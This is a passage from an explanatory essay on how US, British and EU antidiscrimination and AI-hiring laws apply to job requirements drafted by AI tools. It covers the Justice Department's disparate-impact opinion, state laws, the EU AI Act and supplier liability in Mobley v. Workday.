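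The critics' point about incentives is harder to answer, because an employer with a good defence may still prefer to avoid the cost of proving it. Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, replies that the Justice Department offered no evidence that the law forces employers to favour some groups. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) adds that the law protects workers of every race and sex and forbids only *unjustified* impact. These replies address what the law requires, but not what an employer might do to stay out of court. Neither side has shown how often employers respond by adjusting for race rather than by dropping a requirement they can't justify.

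In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Supreme Court held that part of the Voting Rights Act applies only when circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Justice Department lawyers want to read Title VII the same way. Burrows objects that *Callais* concerned a state that had deliberately drawn an electoral district by race, whereas Title VII's disparate impact provisions are race-neutral.

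Defenders of the disparate-impact doctrine argue that it removes barriers that serve no purpose. In 2021, for example, the EEOC won relief for women a trucking company had refused to hire because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test was related to the job, and many of the women had already worked successfully as truck drivers. The National Women's Law Center argues that removing such barriers helps everyone they exclude. If an employer stops checking credit histories for jobs that don't involve money, white men with overdue student loans benefit too.

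For criteria written by AI, the main disagreement is about intent. If a model copies a degree requirement from old advertisements and a manager approves it without thinking, nobody has tried to exclude anyone. The employer still has to justify the requirement under the law as courts have applied it. Under the Justice Department's reading, a worker who challenged the requirement would have little chance of winning, because the doctrine would mainly apply to people who deliberately chose a proxy.

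The opinion also makes testing a draft rule look riskier, because the Justice Department could treat a rewrite that narrows a racial gap as intentional discrimination. Recording a job-related reason for each change would reduce that risk but not eliminate it while the government holds this view.

The opinion doesn't bind the courts. The Washington Examiner's *Justice Department sets stage for end of racial hiring quotas* welcomes the opinion but acknowledges that it changes neither the statute nor precedent. The newspaper hopes the opinion will lead the Supreme Court to resolve the conflict between disparate impact and equal protection.

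### State, British and European law

State law now matters more because a state can enforce its own antidiscrimination law whatever federal agencies do. In September 2026, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states, including California, New York and Illinois, reaffirmed in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that their states' laws cover both intentional discrimination and unjustified disparate impact. The guidance creates no new rights, but it shows employers that these states still intend to enforce existing ones.

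New York and New Jersey have also recently adopted disparate impact law of their own, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. New Jersey's rules, adopted in December 2025, apply to housing and lending as well as employment. California's regulations on automated employment decisions took effect in October 2025, and an Illinois law on AI in employment followed in January 2026.

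Colorado's law is less certain. HR Dive (2026) reported in March that it was due to take effect at the end of June and would require employers using high-risk AI to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination. Colorado had already postponed the law once, so employers there should check its current text and start date.

Despite the US retreat, indirect discrimination rules in Britain and the EU still apply to a criterion, whether a person or an AI drafted it. Enforcement is difficult there too. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) gives the example of a bank that automatically refuses a loan on its website. The customer doesn't see why, and can't tell whether the bank refuses a disproportionate share of women. An applicant can at least see a requirement in a job advertisement, but not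 how many other people it excludes.

Zuiderveen Borgesius suggests that data protection law could help, because it requires organisations to use personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently. But a model can draft a degree requirement without using anyone's personal data, so that law would normally become relevant only when the employer applied the requirement to real applicants.

### Whether AI hiring laws cover a drafting tool

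The wording of each AI hiring law largely determines whether it covers software that writes a criterion but doesn't apply it. The last column of this table is an interpretation of each law's text, and no court appears to have ruled on the question.

| Law | What it covers | A chatbot that drafts a degree requirement |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Tools whose scores, classifications or recommendations substantially assist or replace human decisions about candidates | Almost certainly not covered |
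| EU AI Act | Systems intended for recruitment or selection | Probably not covered |
| California's regulations | Computer processes that make employment decisions or help people make them | Possibly covered |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | Use of AI in recruitment or hiring that has a discriminatory effect | Probably covered |

New York City requires employers to have an independent auditor check an automated hiring tool every year and to publish a summary of the results. The law applies to tools that produce a "simplified output", such as a score or ranking, to screen people for a job or promotion. If a chatbot writes "bachelor's degree required" and a recruiter later applies that requirement by hand, the law does not require an audit, because no automated tool screened anyone.

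Scoring code written by a language model is a harder case. The city's rules cover a tool only if a computer at least partly chooses its inputs or their weights to improve its accuracy. A statistical model trained on past hires clearly qualifies. A language model that writes a twenty-line scoring function also chooses the inputs and weights, but it may never test them against data. An employer could also avoid the law by giving the score no more weight than its other criteria.

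Even when Local Law 144 applies, it doesn't set a minimum impact ratio. The required audit reports ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, alone and in combination, but doesn't have to cover age or disability. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.6 and still comply, though that ratio would be useful evidence for a lawsuit under Title VII.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems for recruiting or selecting people, "in particular" those that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. Software sold specifically to write job requirements might count as a system for recruiting or selecting people. However, the Act exempts some preparatory tasks that pose no significant risk, and the supplier could argue that drafting is one of them. A general chatbot fits the definition less well because its supplier doesn't intend it for recruitment. An employer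 that turned one into a tool for ranking applicants could take on the supplier's legal duties.

It is unclear whether the Act covers scoring code written by a language model. The Act's introductory notes exclude systems that follow rules defined "solely by natural persons", meaning people, so this code doesn't fit the exclusion. But the Act's definition of an AI system requires some inference, and the finished code may be an ordinary program that infers nothing. Two identical programs could therefore have different legal positions depending on whether a person or a model wrote them.

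The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. A delay wouldn't suspend the equality directives, so a rejected applicant could still challenge the criterion under them.

The list also covers systems that assess whether people qualify for public benefits, but it doesn't mention systems that draft the eligibility rules. A ministry that uses AI to draft a rule for every family could therefore face none of the strict duties that would apply if it used AI to decide one family's claim.

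California's definition is broader because it includes software that "facilitates human decision making" about jobs. The regulations exclude ordinary word processors and spreadsheets, so a supplier might argue that its drafting tool is closer to those. A worker could answer that the tool does more than format text because it proposes who should qualify.

Illinois law probably comes closest to covering criteria drafted by AI. It defines AI to include systems that generate content as well as those that make predictions or decisions, and it forbids employers to use AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect in recruitment or hiring. It also bans using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group. If a model drafted a degree requirement and the employer adopted it, a rejected applicant could argue that the use of AI had excluded them. The employer could reply that it would have required a degree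 anyway.

### Who answers for the criterion

The employer is responsible in all these cases, even if it bought the software from a supplier. The main issue in *Mobley v. Workday* is whether the supplier is also responsible. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

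Title VII defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims against Workday but let the disparate impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. She read the complaint as alleging that Workday's software was "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth" but took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

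In May 2025, Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over that they could join the age claim. The potential group is very large. Chang writes that Workday's software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, while *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that it rejected that many.

In March 2026, Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the ADEA, the federal age discrimination law. According to HR Dive, she found the EEOC's longstanding support for that view persuasive. Her ruling conflicts with *Kleber*, the decision about CareFusion's experience cap. An outside applicant could therefore bring such a claim against a similar cap in Lin's court in San Francisco but not in a federal court in Chicago, which has to follow *Kleber*. The Justice Department's opinion doesn't address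 age claims.

In June 2026, Lin ruled that California law could apply to applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly directed the screening from its California headquarters. She also let the plaintiffs proceed with a claim that the software used signs of disability, including gaps in employment. She had dismissed an earlier version of that claim for lack of factual detail. The gap rule in a model's scoring code could lead to the same kind of claim.

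Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology looks only at qualifications. That would be a good answer to a claim of disparate treatment but not disparate impact, since Duke Power could have said the same about its diploma rule. The June decision was not a ruling on the merits, as the law firm Duane Morris points out, and nobody has yet proved that Workday's software discriminates.

Chang argues that a supplier is an agent when an employer hands it the substance of a decision. Control is normally part of agency, and Workday's lawyers could object that an employer doesn't control software whose workings it can't see. Chang answers that the employer keeps the *right* to control it, since it can change the settings, override a result or end the contract. By contrast, a supplier of spreadsheet software isn't an agent if an employer uses the software to sort workers by birthdate and reject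 everyone over 40.

Chang's test wasn't designed for drafting tools, but it suggests these results:

| Arrangement | Is the supplier also liable? |
|---|---|
| A recruiter asks a general chatbot for requirements and adopts them | Probably not |
| An employer runs an open-weight model on its own computers | No |
| A supplier's software ranks applicants and recruiters almost always follow it | Probably |
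| A supplier's software chooses the criteria and rejects applicants itself | Yes |

Chang supports the first result with *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case in Georgia. A journalist recognised that an answer from ChatGPT was false, and the court ruled for OpenAI. In Chang's view, the journalist was still the decision-maker. A recruiter who reads and adopts a draft is in a similar position, at least formally.

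The coin-flip experiment casts some doubt on that comparison, because the analysts were free to reject the agent's choices but usually accepted them. Chang would treat a supplier as an agent if recruiters almost always accepted its recommendations about candidates. A worker could argue that a supplier should also count as an agent if its proposed requirements go into advertisements unchanged. California's definition of an agent may support this argument, because it includes anyone who performs "a function traditionally exercised by the employer" on the employer's behalf, and deciding what a job requires is such a function.

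Judge Lin's distinction could also leave a gap when two suppliers are involved. Suppose one company's chatbot drafts a degree requirement, the employer adopts it, and another company's software rejects everyone without a degree. The first supplier can say that it made no decision about any applicant. The second can say that it mechanically applied the employer's criterion. The employer alone would then be liable for a requirement that the first supplier's chatbot drafted.

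In Britain, a supplier can be liable if it acts as the employer's agent or knowingly helps the employer to discriminate. A company whose chatbot suggests a common job requirement would seldom know enough about the employer or its applicants to count as knowingly helping.

An employer and its software supplier can agree by contract who pays for legal claims. Chang notes that Workday already negotiates this with its customers. An employer buying drafting software could ask the supplier to test many drafts and share the results, or to cover some of the employer's losses if a requirement proves unlawful.

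Applicants may find it much harder to see the results of bias tests. A judge has ruled that Workday doesn't have to hand over its bias-testing data because attorney-client privilege protects it, Law360 reports. An employer that tests a draft criterion through its lawyers might also be able to keep the results secret, but would then have trouble using them in court to show that it had taken care.
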